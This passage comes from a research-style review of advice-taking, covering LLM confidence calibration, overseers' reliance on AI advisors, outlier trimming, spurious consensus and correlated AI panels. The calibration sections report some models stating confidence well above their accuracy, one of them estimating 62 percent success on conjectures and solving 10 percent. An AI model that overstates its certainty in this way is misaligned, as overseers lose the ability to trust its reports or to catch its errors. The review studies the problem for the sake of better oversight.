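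People's preference for AI advice also depends on which human the AI is compared with. The Osaka students preferred ChatGPT to a fellow student, but in the 2025 sessions they preferred a linguist to ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki also describe a study by Larkin and colleagues (2022) in which people changed their medical and financial decisions more for a human expert than for an AI. This fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that people give more weight to advisors described as high quality, such as experts. An overseer checking technical work is more like the Osaka students than like a patient, so they may give an AI advisor about as much weight as a human expert.

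### How an AI's confidence reaches the user

A language model such as ChatGPT produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each option and treat the highest as its confidence in its answer. Users normally see only the answer and the explanation.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the user. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

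The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence on two measures. To measure calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, they grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and perfect discrimination gives 100.

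| | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (percent)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 59 | 69 |
| PaLM 2 | 75 | 60 | 65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 59 | 69 |

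When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may have been partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was therefore right on only 63 percent of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample, so anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide to which answers were correct than their explanations were.

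#### Wording and length

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write explanations saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. The 179 participants who saw these explanations trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. An assistant that always wrote "I am sure" would therefore gain trust for its wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

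Longer explanations also increased trust. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones. The extra words didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their discrimination was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent when the model gave only its answer and stated confidence.

The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. To get these, the researchers kept only the trials on which the wording happened to fit; they didn't build an assistant that worked this way. For GPT-3.5, the wording fit if it was "not sure" when the model's internal confidence was 65 percent or less and "sure" when it was above 75 percent. Both measures improved for all three models.

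These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 20 points and discrimination averaged 65 percent across all the cutoffs they tried, which is a smaller improvement but still better than with ordinary explanations.

But matched wording didn't help people answer the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33 percent of the questions and the model was right on 39 percent. Participants could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. An overseer may not need a better answer, because they can block an AI's proposed action if they doubt it, or ask for another check.

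### How well calibrated are AI models?

Telling users how confident a model is helps them only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time.

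Like people, the models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live and stated the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years. They stated higher chances for wider margins, but the increase was too small. For a margin of one year, they claimed a 34 percent chance on average, but the true chance was about 10 percent. For a margin of 20 years, they claimed 81 percent, and the true chance was 92 percent.

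The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

#### Newer models

Later tests show that newer models vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A model that is 90 percent sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Guessing among the four options with 25 percent confidence each time averages 0.1875.

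Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing and reporting honest confidence in their guesses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, had the worst score, 0.367. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so some of these differences reflect how often the models were right rather than how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

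Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six newer models on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. In the easier version, the models had only the documents they needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90 percent for all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5 percent, but only 83 percent of the answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a confidence of at least 90 percent for 97 of its answers, averaging 94.5 percent, and 95 percent of those answers were correct.

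Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing, so GPT-5.6-sol was probably less overconfident than these figures suggest. With only 41 questions, the models' difference in accuracy could also be due to chance. It is much clearer that they used the scale differently, with GPT-5.6-sol giving higher numbers to nearly everything. An overseer who compared the two models' figures directly would wrongly think GPT-5.6-sol had better grounds for its answers.

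Overconfidence can be much greater on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (August 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. They excluded problems that were already solved or had unclear or faulty statements. For the remaining 87, the model estimated its chance of success at 62 percent on average, but it solved nine, or 10 percent.

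The selection probably made the model look more overconfident than it usually is, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated. It was also predicting whether it could solve a problem, which may be harder than judging an answer it has already given. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could still use the estimates to decide which problem the model should try first, but not to predict how many it would solve.

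#### Models favor their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six recent, publicly downloadable models and found that they were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. This bias resembles one in Trouche and colleagues' participants, who favored whatever number they believed was their own answer.

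The researchers made the models significantly less overconfident, without any retraining, by presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it when they asked for a confidence rating. An overseer could do the same by copying an AI's answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct.

Overseers may have to run such checks themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers often introduce new models and tests without measuring whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy. Two models that are both right 90 percent of the time may look equally good in these tests, even if only one reports lower confidence on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

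### What a displayed confidence score can do

Suppose an overseer sees a confidence score beside each AI answer and accepts only those scoring 90 or more. We can use Sánchez's results to calculate what would happen. The figures below come from the harder version of the test, in which the models had to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
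| Correct answers accepted | 72 of 95 | 96 of 97 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 23 | 22 of 26 |

With Fable 5, the rule would stop 14 of the 23 wrong answers, but the overseer would also have to check 23 correct ones. With GPT-5.6-sol, it would stop only 4 of the 26 wrong answers. (The table leaves out four wrong answers for which Fable 5 gave no score.)

A displayed score can therefore reduce overreliance only if the model gives lower scores to its wrong answers. If nearly every score is high, an overseer who trusts the scores will accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. Lowering all of GPT-5.6-sol's scores by 17 points would bring its average confidence close to its accuracy but would not help the overseer tell which answers were wrong.

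Even professionals may not benefit from a numerical score. Kovach and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists saw an AI's predicted probabilities for conditions such as pneumonia. The predictions changed the radiologists' judgments but didn't improve their performance on average.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they didn't allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own, such as a shadow on an X-ray that both had relied on.

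### When the AI agrees or disagrees

Kovach and colleagues tested how people react to an AI that gives a verdict without saying how sure it is. The "DGP" in their title stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice. Each of 377 participants in the United States saw 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. The AI was right 76 percent of the time, and the participants' first judgments were right 61 percent of the time.

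Participants and the AI agreed in 62.5 percent of cases. They would have agreed in about 56 percent if their errors had been independent, so they tended to misjudge the same faces. When they agreed, they were right about 80 percent of the time, and when they disagreed, the AI was right about 70 percent of the time. On average, then, participants should have become much more confident when the AI agreed with them and usually changed their minds when it disagreed.

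Instead, they left their estimate unchanged in 79 percent of cases. They disagreed with the AI in 37.5 percent of cases, so they must have kept their own estimate in more than two-fifths of those disagreements.

A simple rule describes the average response well: people keep their estimate if the AI agrees, and move it 56 percent of the way toward 50 percent if the AI disagrees. For example, someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a person is over 21, and then sees "More likely Over 21", would move to about 32 percent. Under this rule, disagreement can weaken a person's belief but never reverse it. Individual participants varied, and some did change their answers.

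Half of the participants were told how the researchers had trained the AI, how often it was right overall, and how often it gave each verdict for people over and under 21, but they revised their beliefs much as the other half did. Similarly, Zonca and colleagues found that displaying each advisor's accuracy barely improved how people weighed advice. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate did give it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own judgment gave it less.

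In a 2026 experiment on self-diagnosis, people's confidence rose by 0.96 scale points when an AI agreed with them but fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed.

Reactions this uneven are hard to justify. Before seeing the advice, a person who weighs evidence correctly should expect the possible rises and falls in their confidence to cancel out, because if they expected a net rise, they should already be more confident. A rise of 0.96 points when the AI agrees and a fall of 0.09 when it disagrees cancel out only if it agrees about 9 percent of the time. If it agreed half the time, consulting it would raise people's confidence by an average of about 0.4 points. This calculation assumes that people rated the same diagnosis before and after the advice, but some may have switched to the AI's diagnosis and become confident in that one instead.

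The two experiments had conflicting results on whether an AI's agreement makes people more confident. One possible reason is that people worried about their own symptoms want reassurance more than people judging a stranger's age. The size of the risk for an overseer probably depends on the task, but in both experiments people made too little use of disagreement, even though a second opinion is most likely to reveal a mistake when it differs from the first.

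The timing of AI advice may affect how much it helps. Fu and Hanaki cite a study by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which physicians performed best when they received an AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, and worst when they had no AI advice.

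## Many advisors: disagreement, outliers and false consensus

A judge with one advisor only has to decide how far to move toward the advice, but a judge with several also has to decide whether to ignore an opinion far from the others and how much weight to give unanimous agreement. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with human advisors, who were usually anonymous and whose estimates appeared as numbers on a screen.

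### Using two, four or eight opinions

*Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007) used the same procedure as Yaniv's experiment on historical dates, but with several advisors. In it, 170 students estimated the dates of 24 events, then revised each answer after seeing the answers of two, four or eight other students. The computer picked new advisors for every question from a pool of 90, so the students could not learn whom to trust.

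The researchers also calculated how accurate the students would have been if they had used a fixed rule to combine all the opinions, including their own. The table shows the average error in years. The median is the middle opinion when all are ordered from lowest to highest.

| | Two advisors | Four advisors | Eight advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' first estimates | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Students' final estimates | 51.7 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
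| Average of all opinions | 46.9 | 42.8 | 40.7 |
| Median of all opinions | 46.1 | 41.1 | 36.9 |
| Midpoint of highest and lowest | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.0 |

The students' error fell by 27 percent with two advisors, 28 percent with four and 33 percent with eight. Always taking the median would have reduced it by 35, 41 and 48 percent. Even with eight advisors, the students did only slightly better than if they had taken the midpoint between the highest and lowest opinions without using the other seven.

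One reason is that students often didn't change their answers at all. They kept their first estimate in 38 percent of cases with two advisors, 39 percent with four and 40 percent with eight, although fewer than 5 percent of first estimates were exactly right.

Keeping one's own answer is sometimes sensible. A student who always chose the median of their own and the advisors' answers would keep their own whenever it fell in the middle. If the student is as accurate as the advisors, this should happen about one time in three with two advisors, one in five with four, and one in nine with eight. Students with two advisors therefore kept their answers only a little more often than the median rule would have, though not necessarily on the questions where their answer was the median. Students with eight advisors kept theirs more than three times as often as the rule would have.

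### Two ways to drop an opinion

The students also seem to have left out the advice they disagreed with most. Leaving out distant opinions before combining the rest is called trimming, and its effect depends on the point from which distance is measured.

Suppose the true value is 100, the judge's own estimate is 160, and four advisors say 94, 100, 106 and 130.

| Method | Opinions kept | Result | Error |
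|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the two furthest from the judge's own | 106, 130, 160 | 132 | 32 |
| Drop the highest and the lowest | 100, 106, 130 | 112 | 12 |
| Average all five | 94, 100, 106, 130, 160 | 118 | 18 |

The first method, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming, always keeps the judge's own opinion and drops the advice most likely to correct it. The second, consensus-based trimming, treats the judge's opinion like any other and in this example drops it.

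The researchers checked which rule came closest to the students' final answers. With four or eight advisors, the best-fitting rule was to drop the two pieces of advice furthest from the student's own estimate and average the rest. With two advisors, the best fit was the median of the student's estimate and the two pieces of advice. This rule also somewhat favors the student's own estimate. If the two pieces of advice fall on either side of it, the student keeps it, and if both fall on the same side, the student adopts the nearer one.

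These rules describe the students only roughly. Even the best-fitting rule missed their final answers by 24 to 29 years on average. With eight advisors, egocentric trimming didn't fit significantly better than assuming everyone kept their first answer.

Egocentric trimming hurts accuracy most when there are few advisors. With four, dropping the two opinions furthest from one's own would have left an average error of 50.0 years, compared with 40.4 for dropping the highest and lowest. With eight, the errors would have been 41.3 and 38.8 years. The students with eight advisors were off by an average of 47.8 years, so they would have done better by trimming egocentrically every time. Most of their extra error probably came from the answers they left unchanged.

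#### When outliers deserve less weight

Dropping the highest and lowest opinions, or taking the median, was more accurate than averaging in this experiment because some students' guesses were wildly wrong. One such guess can move an average a long way but hardly affects the median. If one estimate in ten is far from the truth, four advisors will include at least one such estimate about 34 percent of the time, and eight will about 57 percent of the time.

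If errors follow a normal distribution, by contrast, wild guesses are very rare and the plain average is more accurate than the median. Outliers also distort the average less on a scale with fixed ends, such as probability. Yaniv and Milyavsky suggest this is one reason why people in earlier research combined probabilities using weighted averages rather than medians. Trimming also needs enough opinions to work well. With only two advisors, dropping the most extreme of the three opinions, including the person's own, gave an error of 48.9 years, worse than averaging them all.

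Yaniv and Milyavsky leave open whether trimming would work as well with experts, who may disagree less than students do. But experts can still disagree widely. Yaniv and Milyavsky mention a 2005 report in *Nature* that the Indian government wanted to stop forecasters from posting "dramatically different" monsoon predictions online because the conflict would confuse the public.

### One near opinion and one far one

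Yaniv and Milyavsky's second experiment tested directly whether people give less weight to distant advice. For each of 28 questions, a computer generated two pieces of advice by shifting a student's first answer earlier or later. If the middle half of earlier students' answers to a question spanned 100 years, for example, the near advice was 30 years from the student's answer and the far advice was 90. Each could point toward the correct answer or away from it.

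The 75 students gave their own opinion a mean weight of 0.71, leaving 0.29 for the two advisors together. Equal weighting would have given each of the three opinions 0.33. Students who knew more about the dates gave their own opinion 0.83, and those who knew less gave it 0.60.

The figure of 0.71 exaggerates how firmly students held to their first answers. It is based on how far they stayed from the average of the two pieces of advice, which is misleading when one is above the student's first answer and the other below. Suppose a student says 1800, the near advice is 1830 and the far advice is 1710, so the average advice is 1770. A student who ignores the far advice and moves halfway to the near one ends at 1815. This counts as a weight of 1.5 on their own opinion, even though they gave the near advice as much weight as their first answer.

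This explains why the weight was 1.01 when the near advice pointed toward the truth and the far advice pointed away. The measure is easier to interpret when both pieces of advice were on the same side. Students then gave their own opinion a weight of 0.54 if the advice pointed toward the truth and 0.63 if it pointed away. Both weights are well above a third, but the difference between them shows that students had some sense of which advice to trust. Their error fell by 15 percent when both pieces of advice pointed toward the truth and rose by 20 percent when both pointed away.

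A separate analysis estimated that, on average, the student's own estimate had a weight of 0.49 in the final answer, the near advice 0.37 and the far advice 0.16. These weights are less certain than they look, because the advice was always close to the student's answer, which makes the three contributions hard to separate. In an analysis using another method, the less knowledgeable students appeared to rely more on the far advice than on the near advice.

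In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, consistently found that people gave less weight to advice very far from their own estimate than to moderately distant advice. They also gave less weight to very close advice, often because they saw no reason to change their answer.

### When one advisor agrees with the judge

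An advisor who agrees with the judge can also reduce the influence of the others. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (Molleman, Tump and colleagues, 2020), 95 people in the United States looked at pictures of groups of animals for six seconds each and estimated the number of animals. They then saw three earlier participants' estimates and answered again.

The researchers chose these three estimates so that their average was always about the same relative distance from the participant's first answer, in the direction of the truth, but they varied how the estimates were arranged. The example estimates in the table are for someone whose first answer was 60, and they average 80 in each row.

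| Arrangement | Example | Average move toward the peers' mean |
|---|---|---|
| All three close together | 78, 80, 82 | 42% |
| Two fairly near, one far | 72, 72, 96 | 37% |
| Evenly spread, one very near | 64, 80, 96 | 29% |
| One very near, two far | 64, 88, 88 | 28% |

Someone who gave all four opinions equal weight would have moved 75 percent of the way in every row. People moved much less, and they moved least when one peer nearly agreed with them. They were then more likely to keep their own answer or adopt that peer's. When no peer was close, they compromised more often but rarely moved past the nearest peer.

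Disagreement among the peers also mattered, but seemingly less than having one very near peer. When no peer was very near, spreading the estimates out reduced the average move from 42 to 37 percent. Among the widely spread sets, having one very near peer instead of two fairly near ones reduced it from 37 to 28 percent.

The four opinions in the last row form two pairs, 60 and 64 against 88 and 88. The judge has no obvious reason to favor the first pair except that it includes their own answer. Yet a judge who moves 28 percent of the way toward the advisors' average ends at about 66, while the average of all four opinions is 75. An overseer with three AI advisors might likewise hear one confirm their first impression and pay too little attention to the two that don't.

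### Dissenters

When people have no opinion of their own, they drop the outlier from the group instead. In *Combining advice*, Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004) had participants combine forecasts of the next day's temperature in unnamed places in the United Kingdom. Participants couldn't have a useful opinion of their own without knowing the places, and they relied heavily on trimming the forecasts furthest from the consensus.

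In the main part of the study, participants got feedback, and the outlying opinion was sometimes accurate. Feedback easily strengthened their habit of discounting outliers, but it was harder to teach them to give outliers more weight. This matters if a dissenting advisor has information that the others lack, because a judge who starts by ignoring the dissenter may need a lot of evidence to stop doing so.

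When two advisors disagree on a yes/no question, neither is an outlier, so the judge's own view has to break the tie. In the original judge-advisor experiment, as Yaniv and Milyavsky describe it, people had two advisors and answered questions with two possible answers. Those who answered before seeing the advice were more accurate than those who saw the question and the advice together or saw only the advice. In the calorie experiments, by contrast, people did better when they didn't know which food they were judging. They had five or six numbers to combine, so they could get a good answer from the advice alone.

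### Do many advisors overload the judge?

People gain less from eight advisors than one might expect. This may be because extra advisors add little information, because people find it too hard to combine many opinions, or because they give up and ignore all the advice.

In Yaniv and Milyavsky's first experiment, taking the median of one's own answer and the first two pieces of advice would have reduced the average error by about 24 years. Two more advisors would have reduced it by another 5 years, and a further four by about 4 more. Even a judge with unlimited time and attention would therefore gain much less from the later advisors than from the first two.

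Students ignored all the advice about as often with two advisors as with eight. This counts against the idea that people give up when they have many advisors, at least for numerical estimates from up to eight of them. When people do give up, disagreement among the advisors may be a better explanation than their number. Yaniv and Milyavsky suggest that conflicting advice can lead a judge to discount all of it, and they cite research by Slovic (1993) that public disputes among experts lower trust in every expert opinion.

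It is less clear whether people find many opinions too hard to combine. The gap between the students' final error and the median's error grew from about 6 years with two advisors to 9 with four and 11 with eight. The task may have become too difficult, or the students may have found it easy but kept giving their own opinions the same weight however many advisors they had. If everyone is equally accurate, a judge's own opinion should get a third of the weight with two advisors but only a ninth with eight.

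People seem to adjust too little for the number of advisors. In four studies reported in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009), people rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, but the size of a group had only a modest effect on how much they used its advice.

Molleman and colleagues also found that people can combine four numbers well. In some rounds, participants didn't see the picture of the animals and had to answer from four peers' estimates alone. Their answers were close to the average of the four, with somewhat more weight on estimates that were close together. Participants who had seen the picture also had four opinions to combine, their own and three peers', but they stayed much closer to their own.

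Neither of these experiments tested mental load directly, which would mean keeping the number of advisors the same and giving some judges less time or a second task. Both also used bare numbers as advice, which people can take in at a glance. An overseer with eight AI advisors might have to read eight long explanations, so overload could still be a serious problem in practice.

Showing the overseer a summary might help. In *Learning From Aggregated Opinion*, 886 people in three experiments saw other people's opinions summarized as a proportion. Most of their judgments were close to those of a Bayesian model, which combined the proportion with what they already believed. Some people used other strategies.

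### Averaging a few of the best

A judge who knows the advisors' track records can average only the opinions of the best few. Mannes and colleagues call this group a small crowd and typically use three to six people. Averaging their opinions keeps much of the benefit of canceling errors and leaves out the worst advisors. The judge also doesn't have to identify the single best person, which is much harder than identifying several good ones.

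The researchers tested the method on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. They ranked people by their accuracy on all earlier questions, and for the economists they gave recent forecasts more weight. The table shows each method's average error as a percentage of a typical individual's error. The figures for small crowds are averages over groups of two to ten.

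| | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person so far | 75% | 90% |
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Average of a small crowd | 58% | 76% |

Small crowds were clearly more accurate than the person with the best record so far. Their advantage over the average of everyone was not statistically significant, although crowds of some sizes did significantly better, such as the top seven in the laboratory data and the top six among the economists.

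The main practical advantage of small crowds may be that people are willing to use them. In another experiment, 80 students earned money for accurately forecasting an interest rate over 24 periods. They saw the past performance of 11 economists and chose whose forecasts to use. When students could choose only between a single economist and the average of all 11, they chose a single economist 80 percent of the time. When they could also average any smaller group, they chose a single economist only 13 percent of the time and a small crowd 59 percent of the time.

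Their results improved only slightly, with an average error of 0.50 percentage points compared with 0.52. Averaging all 11 economists every time would have given an error of 0.48, and only 16 of the 80 students did better. Students often picked just two economists. The three with the best results in the previous period would have given an error of 0.47, and the best six 0.46.

People seem to choose small crowds mainly as a hedge against picking the wrong person, and probably not because they understand why averaging works. In a survey, 201 adults read about five forecasters whose average errors ranged from 20 to 40 people per film, and chose whose forecasts to use. Of these adults, 82 chose two forecasters and 59 chose three, while only 44 chose one and 11 chose all five. People who doubted that the best forecaster would stay the best were more likely to choose a few, while those who believed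 that averaging improves accuracy were more likely to average all five. However, the beliefs that the researchers measured explained only a small part of people's choices.

For an overseer, the main difficulty is getting the track records. Without them, the overseer might pick the most confident few instead.

### What shared error does to the number of advisors

Having many advisors is worth less when they tend to make the same errors, and we can calculate how much less. Suppose n advisors are equally accurate, each with error variance v, and any two advisors' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, knowing one advisor's error doesn't help us predict another's, and if r is 1, they all make identical errors.

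The variance of the sum of their errors has two parts. The advisors' own variances add up to n × v. Each advisor also shares error with the n − 1 others, which adds n × (n − 1) × r × v. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of their average:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent advisors, it would be v divided by their number. The n advisors are therefore worth this many independent ones:

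equivalent number of independent advisors = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Advisors | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 1.67 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that advisors with a correlation of r between them are equivalent to at most 1/r independent advisors. With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand advisors are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The formula also applies to AI systems, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was worth about two independent judges.

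The correlation doesn't capture a constant bias that all the advisors share, which averaging leaves in place, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes.

The formula helps explain why eight advisors were only moderately better than two in Yaniv and Milyavsky's experiment. If we use the squares of the average errors as a rough measure of variance, averaging three opinions was equivalent to averaging about 2.3 independent ones, five to about 2.6 and nine to about 3.1. These figures correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2, even though the students answered separately. They probably found the same questions hard and had similar misconceptions about history.

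#### The value of a different advisor

The formula also shows how much a judge can gain from an advisor who makes different mistakes. Suppose a judge has five equally accurate advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, so they are worth 1.47 independent ones. A sixth advisor of the same kind raises this only to 1.50. An equally accurate advisor whose errors are independent of the others' raises it to 2.47, but only if the judge gives that advisor about 40 percent of the weight. A simple average of all six is worth 2.00.

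Trimming can lose this benefit. Suppose the truth is 100. Four advisors who relied on the same faulty source say 128, 130, 131 and 133, and a fifth who used another source says 103. The average of all five is 125. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates removes the 103 and raises the average to about 130, which is further from the truth. The median is also 130. Trimming works well when outliers are careless guesses, as they often were in Yaniv and Milyavsky's experiment, but badly when most of the advisors share a mistake. A judge who sees only the five numbers can't tell which is the case without finding out where each advisor's information came from.

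### Spurious consensus

Advisors who make similar errors tend to agree, and agreement can make a judge more confident. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) tested whether people take this into account. Participants estimated the calories in foods, saw three other people's estimates and answered again. They also rated their confidence and could bet on their final answers.

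On half the questions, the three estimates came at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they came from those in the pool closest to the participant's own estimate. Participants could read which method applied in a heading on the screen, according to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*.

Estimates selected for agreeing with the judge can't correct the judge's mistake. Suppose a food has 200 calories and the judge says 300. The three estimates closest to the judge's might be 290, 300 and 315, and averaging them with the judge's own gives about 301. Three randomly chosen estimates might be 180, 230 and 330, which would bring the average down to 260.

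Participants gave more accurate final answers with the random advisors but were more confident with the selected ones. Advice raised their confidence only when it came from the selected advisors, and they bet on 58 percent of the answers they gave with those advisors, compared with 42 percent with the random ones. Yaniv and colleagues report that participants knew how the opinions had been chosen, so they had the information they needed to discount the agreement but apparently didn't use it.

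#### Agreement with each other or with the judge?

The selected estimates were close both to one another and to the judge's own. In *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017) separated agreement among advisors from closeness to the judge by adding a third condition, in which related advisors agreed with one another but gave estimates far from the judge's. Judges' confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to their own estimates. Gains in accuracy depended on whether the advisors were independent, which supported the original study.

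*A consistency account of advice taking* (2020) offers a way to combine these findings. It describes three experiments that separately varied how much the advisors agreed and how far their advice was from the judge's opinion. Neither factor alone could explain the results. People seemed to respond to how consistent all the available opinions were, including their own. On this account, an overseer would be most likely to become overconfident when several advisors agree with one another and with the overseer's first impression.

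#### When people notice a common source

People can also overrate agreement when they haven't given an estimate of their own. Yousif and colleagues (2019) had people read several reports that reached the same conclusion, for example about Japan's economy. The reports relied either on different primary sources or all on the same one. In four experiments, people were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after saying that a consensus based on independent sources was more believable. But they did discount a false consensus about events that people had witnessed directly.

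In an online exchange with Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that people often give a group of advisors little more weight than a single one, and that this could protect them if the advisors all got their opinions from the same source. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel replied that their results showed people giving too little weight to independent advisors who disagreed and too much to related advisors who agreed. A habit of discounting groups would have protected people only if they had applied it to the related advisors.

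People vary in how they respond to shared sources. In an experiment with 60 claims, almost everyone found a claim more persuasive when others agreed on it, but only about a third responded to whether the sources were independent. A quarter of that third were more persuaded by the dependent sources.

People did better when the advice itself made the common source obvious. In another experiment, participants read that three friends thought a restaurant wasn't great. They gave these opinions less weight if each friend added that Peter had called it disappointing. An overseer might therefore discount shared evidence more readily if each AI advisor named its source beside its recommendation, instead of leaving the overseer to look it up.

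## Experiments with several AI advisors

Judges with many human advisors could usually settle on a number between the estimates they saw. In most experiments with several AI advisors, people instead choose between two answers, so they have to side with one advisor or another when the advisors disagree.

### A second opinion on an AI's advice

The simplest panel is an AI model plus one other advisor. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews of almost 300 words were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answer for each review, and some people also saw a second opinion from another online worker.

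In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. They took longer to decide and were more confident in their correct decisions. Reliance on the AI changed most when the second opinion often contradicted it.

In the second experiment, with 516 participants, the researchers told some people that the second opinion came from another AI model. The results were much the same, so people seem to have responded to the second opinion's content rather than its supposed source.

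Lu and colleagues think people gained so little because the second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right. This is hard to avoid if the AI is fairly accurate. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an independent second advisor is right 70 percent of the time. The second advisor will contradict the AI on 24 of the 80 cases the AI got right and 14 of the 20 it got wrong. So 24 of the 38 disagreements are false alarms, and the disagreements help only a person who can look at the case again and tell which advisor is right.

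In a third experiment, with 336 participants, some people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong AI advice less often than comparable people without the option, and they didn't reject more correct advice. This happened only when the second advisor usually agreed with the AI. Among everyone who had the option, whether or not they used it, the results resembled those of the earlier experiments.

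### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Panels with an odd number of advisors avoid ties on yes/no questions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people panels of one, three or five AIs. Their two studies had 348 participants in total, all online workers who did the tasks in Japanese. The first study, with 260 participants, compared the three panel sizes.

Each participant worked on one of three tasks:

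- Income: did an American adult earn more than $50,000 a year in about 1994?
- Recidivism: would a defendant in Florida commit another offense within two years?
- Dating: did a person at a speed-dating event want to meet their partner again?

For each of 50 cases, participants read a short profile, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then read each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, and answered again. They learned the correct answers only for three practice cases. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64 percent of the time on average.

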